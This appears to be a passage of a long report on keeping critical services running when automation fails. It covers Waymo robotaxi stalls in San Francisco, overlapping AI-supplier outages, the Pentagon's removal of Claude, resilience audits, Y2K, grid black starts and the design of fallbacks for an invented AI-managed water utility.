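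City records show that the arrangement worked badly. Cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Some accounts of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that is nearly twice the local fleet, so the figure must count stops rather than cars. Based on Waymo's own count of dark signals crossed, cars made about one long stop for every four or five of them. This ratio is rough because some cars may have stopped elsewhere, for instance behind another stuck car.

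Most of the cars eventually moved again without anyone having to retrieve them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and that police, firefighters or other emergency workers had to move a car twice. Those retrievals are about 4 per cent of the long stops.

At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

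#### Nobody free to answer the phone

When a car got stuck, the city's fallback was to telephone Waymo. GSMinfo reports that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, while 911 calls rose by 40 per cent. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, writes that the calls went unanswered, but also quotes a city spokesperson who said that staff had spent most of the time on hold.

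Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the emergency hotline. The same overloaded operation was handling both the cars' requests and the dispatchers' calls, and dispatchers most needed help when the cars were having the most trouble.

Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., two hours after it had told journalists that its cars were still serving the city. Text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive suggest that the company did not tell him straight away, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. The override worked to the extent that Waymo could take its whole fleet out of service, but staff still had to get the cars off the streets and back to their depots.

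#### Did the phone network fail too?

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the power cut also disabled 5G mobile service and that the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's own account leaves out this cause. If the report is right, this was a common-cause failure, because the same outage made the cars need human help and broke their link to the people who could provide it.

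The two explanations would call for different remedies, since extra staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a car without a signal. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators were wrong to require one. Waymo's figures suggest that many cars stayed in contact, because a backlog can form only if requests arrive. Both problems may have occurred in different parts of the city, but there is no public count of how many stops each caused.

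### Why help sized for normal days runs out

Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long each response takes, but a hypothetical example shows why the system could fail so suddenly. If 800 cars each need a one-minute check every two hours, the checks take 400 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy about 7 people. If a power cut raises the rate to six checks an hour for each car, the same fleet needs 80 people.

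A cautious company might have 20 people on duty, nearly three times what it needs on a normal day. They can complete 20 checks a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets one every 40 minutes. If a car can drive for about ten minutes between checks, it spends ten of those 40 minutes driving, one being checked and 29 waiting. At any moment about 580 cars, nearly three quarters of the fleet, are standing still because the company has only about a quarter of the staff it now needs.

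Sharing staff among cities helps when only one city has a problem, because agents who normally help cars in Phoenix can help cars in San Francisco. Waymo told the hearing that it could add remote help as demand rose. But even if all 70 of its agents had served only San Francisco, they could not have kept up with the demand in this example, and cars elsewhere would have had no remote help.

The order in which staff help the cars also matters. Some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff may have to free one car before another can move. If each agent takes the next request in the queue, some will respond to cars that are still blocked.

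NERL, which controls UK air traffic, ran short of terminals for typing in flight plans in 2023 for the same reason. In both cases, the number of people on hand reflected how often the automation failed on ordinary days, which is a poor guide to the staffing required when every car or every flight plan needs a person within the same hour.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often the cars request checks. It sent the fleet an update that alerts cars to local power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. In the invented example, cutting the checks from six an hour to one would reduce the staff needed from 80 to about 13, so the 20 people on duty would be enough. Hiring 60 more people would also work, but they would have little to do on most days.

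Fewer checks also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake, so dropping them is safe only if the cars' own judgement at junctions with dark signals is good enough. Waymo says its cars crossed 7,000 such signals without incident, which is some evidence that it is. However, agents had confirmed the choice at an unknown number of them, so those crossings did not all test the cars' judgement alone.

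Waymo also said it had trained its hotline staff further, set priorities among urgent problems and improved its staffing for major incidents. It would not tell the city's supervisors how many people it had added, what its ratio of agents to cars was, or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. City officials wanted their "avoid the area" notices to reach the cars' software directly. Waymo's representative said he could not commit to that at the hearing.

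A state law passed in 2024 required companies like Waymo to have a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. That would be a great improvement on 53 minutes, but the law guarantees only that somebody answers. San Francisco's fire department told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even after firefighters reach them.

### Did the later stoppages have the same cause?

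Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco's streets again on 4 July 2026, three days after that deadline. A fireworks display had drawn nearly 100,000 people. Traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures left around a dozen cars with nowhere to go, and some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that clearing the cars took several hours. Remote advice can't move a car with a flat battery, so the problem was a shortage of tow trucks and access rather than of remote staff.

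Waymo had prepared for that evening by reducing its service near the waterfront and sending a representative to the city's emergency centre, according to Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*. Lurie thought this was clearly insufficient. He asked California to require companies to move stuck cars immediately, adjust routes and service areas in real time, share data on stranded cars with the city, and prove they can handle large crowds. Because the state issues the permits, the city has little power over the fleets, even though it has to deal with stranded cars.

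On 18 November, an exceptionally wet storm flooded parts of San Francisco, and at least five Waymo cars got stuck, by the mayor's count. Waymo had already reduced the number of cars on the road, and it suspended the service at about 11 a.m., according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stood at a flooded junction for half an hour before staff remotely moved it into another lane.

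Waymo had known for months that its software might let cars drive into standing water on faster roads. In May it recalled nearly 4,000 cars because of this flaw. Later that month, a journalist's Waymo taxi got stuck three times during a storm in Atlanta (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo said the flooding had begun before the weather service issued an alert. It did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which would come without a weather alert.

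The immediate causes were unanswered questions in December, gridlock and flat batteries in July, and water in November. In each case, one local event hit many Waymo cars at once, whereas ordinary faults are scattered and a few people can deal with them one by one. The problem has also affected the Chinese company Baidu. At least a hundred of its driverless taxis stopped in traffic in a single city in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

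By late November Waymo was withdrawing its cars earlier. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the forecast storms. Pausing keeps the streets clear and is reasonable for a taxi company, because passengers have other ways to travel. In Atlanta, a car with a human driver picked up the stranded journalist in about 20 minutes. Other companies provide that fallback, and it would shrink if driverless taxis put most human drivers out of work.

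#### The crash record

According to Waymo's own figures, its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, the benefit is large and accrues every day, not only on the few days when something goes wrong. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars injured nobody. That does not show the cars are safer than human drivers, since most minor collisions between human drivers injure nobody either.

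Crash rates also don't measure the harm that stranded cars do. A taxi stopped at a junction is unlikely to hit anyone and may even improve the company's crash statistics, but those statistics don't count the patient waiting for the ambulance behind it. In June 2026 CNN reviewed hundreds of incidents in which Waymo cars had allegedly entered construction zones, obstructed emergency workers or driven into floods, according to SFist (2026). Like accident reports, such a collection can't show how often these incidents happen. A city could accept both sets of findings, since the cars may be safer than human drivers on an ordinary day but harder to manage in an emergency.

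### Three AI developers on one day

San Francisco's taxis depended on one company, but an organisation that uses AI for office work or software can sign up with a second supplier and switch when the first one fails. Overlapping outages at three competing AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on 3 September 2026 cast some doubt on that plan.

The xAI and Anthropic outages may have been connected. The data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI runs its models, failed while Anthropic was renting computing capacity there. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing problem. Nobody has confirmed a cause common to all three.

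Outages at several AI suppliers on the same day could plausibly be a coincidence. Suppose that each of three suppliers has a noticeable outage on 30 random days a year (an invented figure). Two of them would then have outages on the same day about seven times a year, and all three about once in five years. Outages that overlap by the hour would be rarer, but with so many AI services running all year, occasional clusters are to be expected.

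### How a second supplier can fail as a backup

Anthropic's rented capacity shows how two competitors can share a data centre without their customers knowing. If a customer pays for models from two companies and both run in the same data centre, a power or cooling failure there can stop both, even though the services appear independent. The second contract then adds much less protection than the customer paid for, just as a second data line does when it runs through the same duct as the first.

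Suppliers can also share a cloud company, network provider or security software. A customer can ask about these, but a supplier may move its work between data centres as prices and demand change, so the answer may be out of date within months.

Customers leaving a failed supplier can overload the backup, even when the two suppliers share nothing. Suppose two suppliers each handle 100 requests a second and have capacity for 120. One fails, and half of its customers switch to the other, which now receives 150 requests a second. It has to turn away one request in five or slow everybody down, so its own customers now have an outage too. If all the failed supplier's customers had switched, the second supplier would have had to turn away two requests in five.

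More suppliers make this easier because the extra demand is spread among them. If suppliers are the same size and one fails, each of the others needs spare capacity equal to its normal load divided by the number of suppliers still working. That is 100 per cent of its normal load with two suppliers and 50 per cent with three, and it falls to the 20 per cent in this example only when there are six. Suppliers have little reason to keep so much expensive equipment idle for a competitor's customers.

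A customer who tests the switch to a second supplier on a quiet day can confirm that the supplier's model can do the work, but not that there will be room when the first supplier fails and its other customers switch at the same time. Automatic switching makes this surge worse, since thousands of customers can move within seconds, before the second supplier can add capacity.

The order of events can help distinguish the two mechanisms. If a shared building fails, the suppliers that use it should go down at almost the same moment. If displaced demand is the cause, the second supplier's traffic should rise after the first one fails and before its own service falters. Customers would need traffic records held by the suppliers to learn whether the failures on 3 September were a coincidence.

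### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

A supplier can also become unavailable while its service still works. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its organisations to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within 180 days. The order followed a dispute over the terms of use, in which the Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose and Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

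Some staff moved tasks they had given to Claude back to spreadsheets. Like hospital staff who went back to paper, they could keep working, but more slowly.

Replacing Claude with another model took longer than signing a new contract, because systems built around it had to be recertified before staff could use them with a different model. The length of recertification matters more than the deadline. If recertification takes 270 days (an invented figure) and starts on the day of the order, a unit that uses the old model until day 180 has to manage without one for 90 days, while a unit that complies early, on day 30, has to manage for 240 days.

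Officials expected the disruption to be minimal, which is compatible with the return to spreadsheets. Suppose a unit has 20 weekly tasks, each of which takes two hours with the model and ten without it. Losing the model would add 160 hours of work a week, enough for four full-time staff. The extra work would be negligible for an organisation the size of the Pentagon but significant for the unit, unless it could leave some of the work undone. Officials who support an order also have reason to expect little disruption from it, while staff who like a tool have reason to stress how much they need it.

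Meeting the deadline would show that the software had been removed, but not that something equally good had replaced it. A better measure would compare how much work each unit completed, and how accurately, before the order, during the gap and after the new model was in place. Without that comparison, the case supports only the conclusion that a large organisation could do without a particular AI model for at least some office tasks. Switching to another supplier depended on approvals that took far longer than installing the software.

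Shelby's warning about British banks applies here in a milder form. The Pentagon chose the cut-off date, and Claude kept working until then, so staff could compare its answers with those of a replacement. Customers of the three developers that failed on 3 September had no notice. A control room that lost its forecasting model without notice would have to work with whatever it had already approved, installed and practised using.

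## Audits, surveys and exercises: who has a fallback that works

Before anything fails, an auditor can find out whether an organisation has a fallback, but "having a fallback" can mean several things. The organisation may only have written a contingency plan, its staff may also have tested the plan by switching to the fallback and running it, or it may have shown that the fallback carries enough of the service for long enough. Britain's financial regulators define "enough" through an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption to a service that its operator has decided, or been told, it may allow.

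These measures can produce very different results. At NERL, the UK air traffic control company, staff regularly entered a few flight plans by hand. An auditor before August 2023 would therefore have found a working fallback, although it could handle less than a tenth of the normal volume.

Suppose that 90 of 100 hospitals have a plan for losing their electronic records, 50 have tried it on one ward, and 10 have run the whole hospital on paper for a day (invented figures). A newspaper could correctly report that 90, 50 or 10 per cent are prepared, depending on what it counts as prepared. The highest figure is the easiest to collect because it takes only a questionnaire.

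### When reviewers checked the answers

Until 2023 the British Cabinet Office asked government departments to assess themselves against minimum cyber security measures. From their answers, it estimated that 25 per cent of government organisations met the standard in 2022. In April 2023 it introduced GovAssure, under which departments still assess their own systems but independent reviewers verify the results. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report to Parliament by the public spending watchdog, describes the scheme's first year.

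That year, 35 organisations assessed 72 computer systems they considered critical to their most important services, and independent reviewers examined 58 of them. Departments had largely overestimated their resilience, particularly the least resilient ones. Several basic controls were weak across departments, including response planning, tracking equipment and software, and monitoring for attacks. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, later told MPs that relying on self-assessment had probably been unrealistic, according to Computer Weekly.

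Departments chose which systems to put forward, mostly one to three each, so the 58 systems are not a random sample. The Cabinet Office has not tried to establish how many critical systems the government has. GovAssure also left out at least 228 ageing "legacy" systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them. Few people still have the skills to maintain such systems, so these may be the systems that most need a fallback.

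GovAssure checks departments' defences and plans but not how much work staff could do without computers, so a department could score well and still be unable to pay benefits by hand. The government's security standard calls for a tested response to cyber attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre can help departments exercise their plans, but the National Audit Office found that few departments used this help.

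The audit did not cover businesses, so it left out Britain's water and power companies. Its main lesson for them is that an operator's account of its own readiness is likely to be too favourable if nobody checks it. An audit of a hospital's own computers can also miss a supplier the hospital depends on. In June 2024 a cyber attack on a company that provided pathology services in south-east London led two NHS trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

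In October 2025 the National Audit Office followed up with *Cyber security and resilience*, a guide for audit committees. According to Civil Service World's *'Critical gaps persist'*, the guide suggests asking whether the organisation has a well-prepared plan, exercises it regularly and has adequate backups. A committee could also ask how much of the service kept going in the last exercise, and for how many hours.

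### What financial firms report about AI

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate banks and insurers, published their fourth survey of the firms' use of AI on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86 per cent used AI, compared with 75 per cent in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed, and that most of the detailed results come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Participation was voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), so the results may not represent the whole industry.

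Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53 per cent of those they considered most important. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of provider relationships. Firms classed many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested exit plans, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

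The figure for tested exit plans is the closest measure of fallback among the results that Lewis Silkin and Legal 500 describe. But an exit plan moves work to another supplier over weeks or months, as happened when the Pentagon removed Claude, while a fallback may have to take over within hours. A bank with an excellent exit plan could have no way to check payments for fraud until the move was complete, while one without a plan might still have enough experienced staff to check the largest payments by hand.

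Formal oversight was much more common. Ninety-four per cent of firms had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, and 84 per cent had a central forum for overseeing AI or model risk. This fits Shelby's argument that firms put more effort into making a model trustworthy than into carrying on without it. For their most important bought-in systems, 81 per cent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts, which may entitle a bank to compensation after an outage but don't give it another way to process payments.

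The firms reported on themselves, as government departments did before GovAssure. But a firm that has tested its exit plan has little reason to deny it, and if some firms exaggerated, the true share with tested plans would be even smaller.

A week before the survey appeared, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. The FCA expects firms to stress-test AI systems and maintain fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A question in the next survey about what share of a service firms kept running without AI in their last test, and for how long, would show how many meet that expectation.

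### The RAND Europe project

Much less information is available about AI in water and energy. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes the research institute's project with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The project's starting point is the "limited visibility" of where operators use AI, how dependent they are becoming on it, and whether they have adequate safeguards to recover from disruption.

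RAND Europe is developing a framework for monitoring three dimensions of fragility. The first is exposure, meaning how much AI an operator uses and where. The second is the sources of fragility, which include reliance on a few suppliers, loss of staff skills, and failures that spread between connected systems. The third is the maturity of safeguards, meaning how well the operator can manage those risks and recover. The researchers are studying energy and water in detail, and food and telecommunications more briefly, using documents, interviews, surveys, and workshops with operators and regulators. The project page gives no results yet.

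The separation is useful because a waterworks could score high on one dimension and low on another. A waterworks where AI sets the levels at every pumping station has high exposure, but the danger is modest if each station has a float switch that staff test every month. A waterworks with a single AI forecasting tool has less exposure, but losing that tool could cause more trouble if nobody remembers how to plan the pumping.

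The framework's value will depend on how it measures maturity. Interviews and surveys can establish that an operator has a plan, but GovAssure suggests that operators may overrate it. Operators would find it harder to answer optimistically if asked for the date and results of their last manual run.

### Preparing for the year 2000

The largest effort to prepare fallbacks came in the late 1990s. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 00 as 1900 and then miscalculate or stop. Organisations normally have to guess whether and when a failure will come, but this time they knew the date and could not postpone it.

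In August 1998 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a guide to contingency planning for the year 2000 date change. It advised agencies to plan for failures even if they had repaired their own software, because they also depended on suppliers, telephones and electricity. For each essential process, the guide asked agencies to set the lowest acceptable level of service, write a plan for delivering it, define what would trigger the plan, and name the people who would carry it out. It then asked them to test whether the plan could deliver that level of service in the time available.

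In April 1999 NERC, the North American grid council, held a joint drill in which electricity companies' operators practised working without some of their voice and data links. A dress rehearsal for New Year's Eve followed in September. Operators knew the dates of both drills in advance, which normally makes an exercise less realistic, but they also knew the date of the real event.

The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the problem, including a little over $8 billion by the federal government. Most of the money went to finding and repairing faulty software rather than to fallbacks.

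Very little failed on the night of the Y2K rollover. The Pentagon was one of the few organisations that had to use a fallback. It lost the ability to process data from some spy satellites for several hours, then worked at reduced capacity for a few days.

Sceptics concluded that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs had been wasted. Their best evidence was that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued that, for most systems, organisations could have waited to see what broke and then fixed it. Defenders replied that some of those countries depended less on computers, and that countries which started late could use corrections others had already paid for. Both sides may be right about different systems, because an office can wait a day for a payroll program to be fixed, but a power station can't wait for its safety controls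 to fail before repairing them.

This dispute is mainly about the repairs. The quiet New Year is weak evidence for or against the contingency plans, because hardly anyone had to use them. The preparations show that thousands of organisations can write and rehearse such plans within two years when they have a deadline. An operator preparing for the loss of its control software has no deadline, and it must keep the fallback ready year after year instead of staffing it for one night.

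### How to restart a dead grid

Power companies have to plan for a total grid shutdown, which they can never rehearse in full. Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so they cannot start on their own after a total shutdown. Restarting the grid without outside supply is called a black start.

Restarting a power grid after a total blackout begins at a station that can start itself, often a hydroelectric plant with a small diesel generator or batteries to open the water gates and run the controls. Operators use it to energise a line to a second station, which can then start. They reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand in balance. Connecting too many at once slows the generators, which may then disconnect to prevent damage, while connecting too few can let the voltage rise too high on a long, lightly loaded line.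 Demand is also hard to predict, because a town that normally draws 20 megawatts may draw 30 when all its refrigerators and heaters come on together (invented figures).

The result is an island, a small grid running separately from the rest. Operators build several, then join them. Before closing the switch between two islands, they must match the voltage and frequency on both sides and wait until the alternating currents are in step, since a bad match can damage equipment or shut both islands down again.

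Companies can test parts of a grid restart. In the simplest test, they disconnect one power station from the grid and check that it starts. A more demanding test is to have the station energise a dead line, and a better one is to have it restart another station. None of these tests shows that operators could restore a whole national grid, but each can reveal faults that a review of the written plan would miss.

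How often a company tests also matters. Suppose that each year 5 per cent of working black-start units develop a fault that only a test reveals. About 7 per cent of units would be faulty at any given moment if they were tested every three years, compared with about 2.5 per cent if they were tested yearly.

### Restoring power in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 a blackout struck mainland Spain and Portugal shortly after 12.30 p.m. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member panel chaired by experts from two unaffected grid companies. The panel blamed a combination of factors that included oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the disconnection of generators in Spain.

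ENTSO-E's *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) introduces the panel's earlier factual report, which covers the restoration. According to Power Peak Digest's summary of the findings, eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 3.30 p.m., about three hours after the collapse. Operators had fully restored Portugal's transmission system by 12.22 a.m., just under 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain's by 4 a.m., after about 15 and a half hours.

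Some of the first black-start attempts failed, and certain lines disconnected repeatedly, but the restoration used eight islands, so the failure of one did not stop the rest. Power Peak Digest describes the restoration as a demonstration of resilience and coordination, which seems fair, since operators recovered from those setbacks within a day.

Operators also had power from neighbouring grids that were still running, which a true black start excludes. Hydroelectric plants and links to France and Morocco helped restore supply, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from the EU agency for energy regulators. If the failure had also shut down France's grid, operators would have lost one of those sources, so 15 and a half hours is not a safe estimate for a wider blackout.

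This restoration also doesn't show how well operators could rebuild a grid without their control-room software. The causes ENTSO-E lists involve voltage and generators, not failed computers. By contrast, operators' alarms were down in Ohio in 2003, and crews in Ukraine had to drive to each substation in 2015. Restoration under those conditions would probably be slower, because staff would have to join the islands using local instruments and telephone calls.

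The final report makes 21 recommendations. A summary in the trade publication Digital Substation stresses mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a station's protection systems or automatic voltage regulators. European rules already called for a test at least every three years, so the requirement to test after changes may matter more. A voltage regulator keeps a generator's output voltage steady, and new settings that work well on a normal grid could make the generator trip when it energises a line with no load. Without a test after the change, a station could have this fault for almost three years while still holding a valid test certificate.

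Other organisations can check their own plans against these restoration times. If no fuel had arrived, a hospital with 12 hours of diesel that was among the last places to get its power back would have run out three and a half hours before the Spanish grid was fully restored. A monthly one-hour generator test would not have revealed that shortfall.

### What exercises cannot reproduce

Some shortcomings of exercises are avoidable. Managers tend to schedule them for a weekday morning, when the experienced staff are in the building, whereas NERL's engineer was on call at home on a public holiday. An organisation can hold an exercise at night without warning, pick staff at random to be "absent", and ban the use of the mobile network. This costs more and annoys people, but it better reflects the conditions in which the fallback would have to work.

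Real danger is hard to include in an exercise. When a hospital practises working on paper for a day, staff will rightly look up the electronic record as soon as a patient is at risk. The exercise stops at the point where a real failure would start to do harm, so staff don't find out how they would have managed without the record. A waterworks has the same problem if it practises with the controller off but keeps an operator beside it, ready to switch it back on.

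An organisation also learns little about a long failure from a short exercise. Norsk Hydro's worst-hit division was still relying on workarounds five weeks after its computers were attacked. An organisation can calculate how a backlog would grow from the rates it measures in a four-hour drill, but it can only guess how many mistakes exhausted staff would make in the second week of double shifts.

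Other organisations usually carry on as normal during an exercise. The neighbouring hospital has free beds, the fuel supplier answers the phone, and the second AI supplier has room for more customers. After a common-cause failure, they may all be short of the same things at once. Joint exercises, such as NERC's drills in 1999, can uncover some of these conflicts, for example two hospitals counting on the same diesel delivery.

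Most exercises also begin with an announcement that the system has failed, so staff don't have to notice the failure themselves. Shelby points out that an AI model can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get steadily worse. A bank's credit model might do this when the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer. If the bank's impact tolerance counts only hours of outage, this decline would not breach it, because the service never stopped. An exercise that starts with a complete outage would not test for this kind of failure.

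Organisations could rehearse such a failure in a simulator. For instance, a water company could feed its control room a forecast that drifts a little further from actual demand each hour, without telling the operators. It could measure how long they took to stop trusting the forecast and how well they ran the pumps afterwards. Casner and colleagues ran a similar exercise with airline pilots and found errors they would probably have missed if they had briefed the pilots beforehand.

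## Designing AI-managed infrastructure that people can take back

An exercise can show that a fallback is too small or too slow, but by then an AI may already be running the service. Designing the fallback before the AI takes over is cheaper, because the design determines which controls, staff and contracts the organisation needs.

An invented water utility can illustrate each step. It serves 240,000 people from 20 pumping stations like the one described at the start. Each station has a 1,200-cubic-metre tank and normally supplies 120 cubic metres an hour. Pumping starts when the tank falls to 60 per cent full and stops at 95 per cent. An AI system now adjusts these two levels every hour to use cheap electricity, which saves $400,000 a year, or about $1,100 a day.

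### Map what depends on the AI

Shelby proposes a five-step framework for financial firms that also suits a waterworks. The first step is to list every AI component that each important service relies on. Such lists are often incomplete because products the firm buys can contain AI.

The utility finds four components. The first sets the pump levels using demand forecasts from the second, which an outside company runs over the internet. The third suggests chlorine doses for an operator to approve, and the fourth is a chatbot that summarises maintenance reports.

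The map also has to include whatever connects these components. *CI Fortify* (2026), advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners on disconnecting vital systems in a crisis, lists services that control systems often share with the office network, such as logins, clocks, storage and backups. The utility discovers that its operators log in to the pump controls through a server at head office. Cutting off the office network to stop an attack would lock them out, so the utility gives the control room a separate login server.

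Shelby's second step sorts the components by how critical they are and how easily the firm could do without them. A component is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, and "irreducible" if the service would stop without it. Critical, irreducible components need the most attention, including from the board.

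The utility's pump AI is critical but degradable, as long as the controllers can still use the old levels of 60 and 95 per cent. If a contractor had deleted the program that uses those levels to make room for the AI, it would be irreducible. The chatbot is neither critical nor hard to replace, so the utility spends little effort on it.

### Set an impact tolerance

The utility next decides how much disruption it can allow. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to base a service target on the needs of critical customers, such as hospitals and military sites, and to express it in physical units, such as gallons of water a day. In an earlier guide, *CI Fortify* (2025), the directorate encourages operators to make sure they can cut vital systems off from all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services.

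The utility adopts the three-month period. During that time, no tank may fall below 20 per cent, or 240 cubic metres, which the utility reserves for hospitals and firefighting. A company that bears only part of the loss from a failure has reason to choose a lax tolerance, so a regulator may need to set it.

A tolerance that covers only time and volume is not enough for an AI, which can keep working while its answers get worse. Shelby therefore recommends that the tolerance also cover correctness, and that firms decide in advance "how bad is too bad". The utility treats the demand forecast as failed if it is wrong by more than 15 per cent for three hours in a row.

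### Choose the fallback

The utility could fall back on manual operation, a second AI supplier or fixed rules. Running all 20 stations by hand would take one person at each, day and night. That is 3,360 hours of work a week, or 96 people working 35 hours each. The utility has 12 field staff, who could run only a couple of stations by hand.

A second AI supplier would preserve the savings on electricity, but it would need the same internet connection, and the utility would have to prepare for the switch. An analyst quoted in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* says customers can keep copies of their prompts and outputs but, as far as he knows, cannot transfer logins or a conversation in progress to another model. The overlapping outages of September 2026 lasted two to three hours, according to the same article. On a normal day, a tank at 60 per cent can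 supply the town for four hours before it reaches the reserve, so the utility could get through an outage of that length without a second supplier.

Fixed rules suit the utility best. If the AI stops, each controller returns to 60 and 95 per cent without anyone travelling to the station. The only loss in service is the use of more expensive electricity, which would cost about $99,000 over three months. The utility needs a contract that protects this option. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to keep control over disabling its AI features.

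But all 20 controllers run the same software, so one faulty update could stop them all. The utility therefore adds a mechanical float switch at each station. The switch has its own wiring, and it starts the pump at 58 per cent and stops it at 97. A hand switch remains as the last resort.

### Why some fallbacks must be automatic

A water tank gives people hours to react, but a power grid may give them seconds. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops. Immediately after the failure, before anything else responds, the rate of fall is:

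rate of fall = normal frequency × lost power ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

Suppose a 50-hertz grid loses 1.5 gigawatts of supply while its machines store 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy. The frequency would start falling by 0.25 hertz a second. If nothing responded, it would reach 48.8 hertz in about five seconds, which is barely enough time for an operator to read the alarm.

Relays, devices that measure the grid and open circuit breakers, do this work instead. They can isolate a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. When the frequency falls too low, they disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. On 9 August 2019, relays in Great Britain cut off about a million customers when the frequency reached 48.8 hertz, and engineers restored their supply within an hour.

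Automatic protection can also act when it shouldn't. Earlier in the same event, protective devices at many small generators disconnected them unnecessarily, which deepened the shortage. People have to check these devices' settings beforehand because they cannot correct them during the event.

The same principle applies to limits on an AI. Sharma and Pursiainen cite an international technical report that discusses non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. At the utility, each controller rejects any AI instruction to let a tank fall below 60 per cent before pumping starts. The AI cannot change this limit, so it can't save electricity by leaving the crew less time to act.

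### Models from nuclear plants and airliners

Nuclear engineers have long designed backups for software. A plant's protection system automatically shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling. It usually has several parallel channels, so that it still works if one fails. When digital systems began to replace older electronics, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recognised that one programming error could disable every channel.

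Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants to assume that such a common-cause failure could happen. They work through the events in the plant's safety analysis, and if the failure could disable a safety function, they must provide another means of protection that is unlikely to share the fault. This can be a less rigorously qualified system, provided it is good enough for the job.

The policy also calls for separate displays and manual controls in the main control room, so that operators can start a whole safety function, such as cooling the core, without operating each valve individually. In 2023 the NRC gave applicants more freedom to use risk analysis to justify other arrangements.

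A waterworks can copy the reasoning behind nuclear-grade equipment without needing the equipment itself. The float switch is simple and shares no software with the controller, unlike NERL's backup flight planning computer, which shared software with the primary one.

Airliners offer a different model, in which automation drops away in stages. On the Airbus A320, computers normally interpret the pilot's movements of the stick and keep the aircraft within limits on pitch, bank and speed. After certain faults, the computers switch to a mode with fewer protections, and after others, the control surfaces follow the stick directly. If every flight-control computer fails, pilots can still use the rudder pedals and a mechanical trim wheel to keep the aircraft steady while they try to restore the computers. On the Boeing 777, pilots can also select the simplest electronic mode with a switch.

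Reducing automation in stages avoids a sudden jump from full automation to none, but people have to know which stage they are in. Air France 447 lost some of its protection against stalling just as the crew had to take over. The utility's stations also have stages, from AI control to fixed levels, a float switch and a hand switch, so a large indicator at each station and in the control room shows which stage is active, and staff practise using each one.

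### Size it for the worst day

On the hottest day of the year, each station's customers use 180 cubic metres an hour, 50 per cent more than usual. Suppose a faulty update stops all the controllers that day and a few float switches stick. A separate alarm sounds at any station where the tank falls to 55 per cent. The tank then has 420 cubic metres above its reserve, enough to supply customers for 2 hours and 20 minutes.

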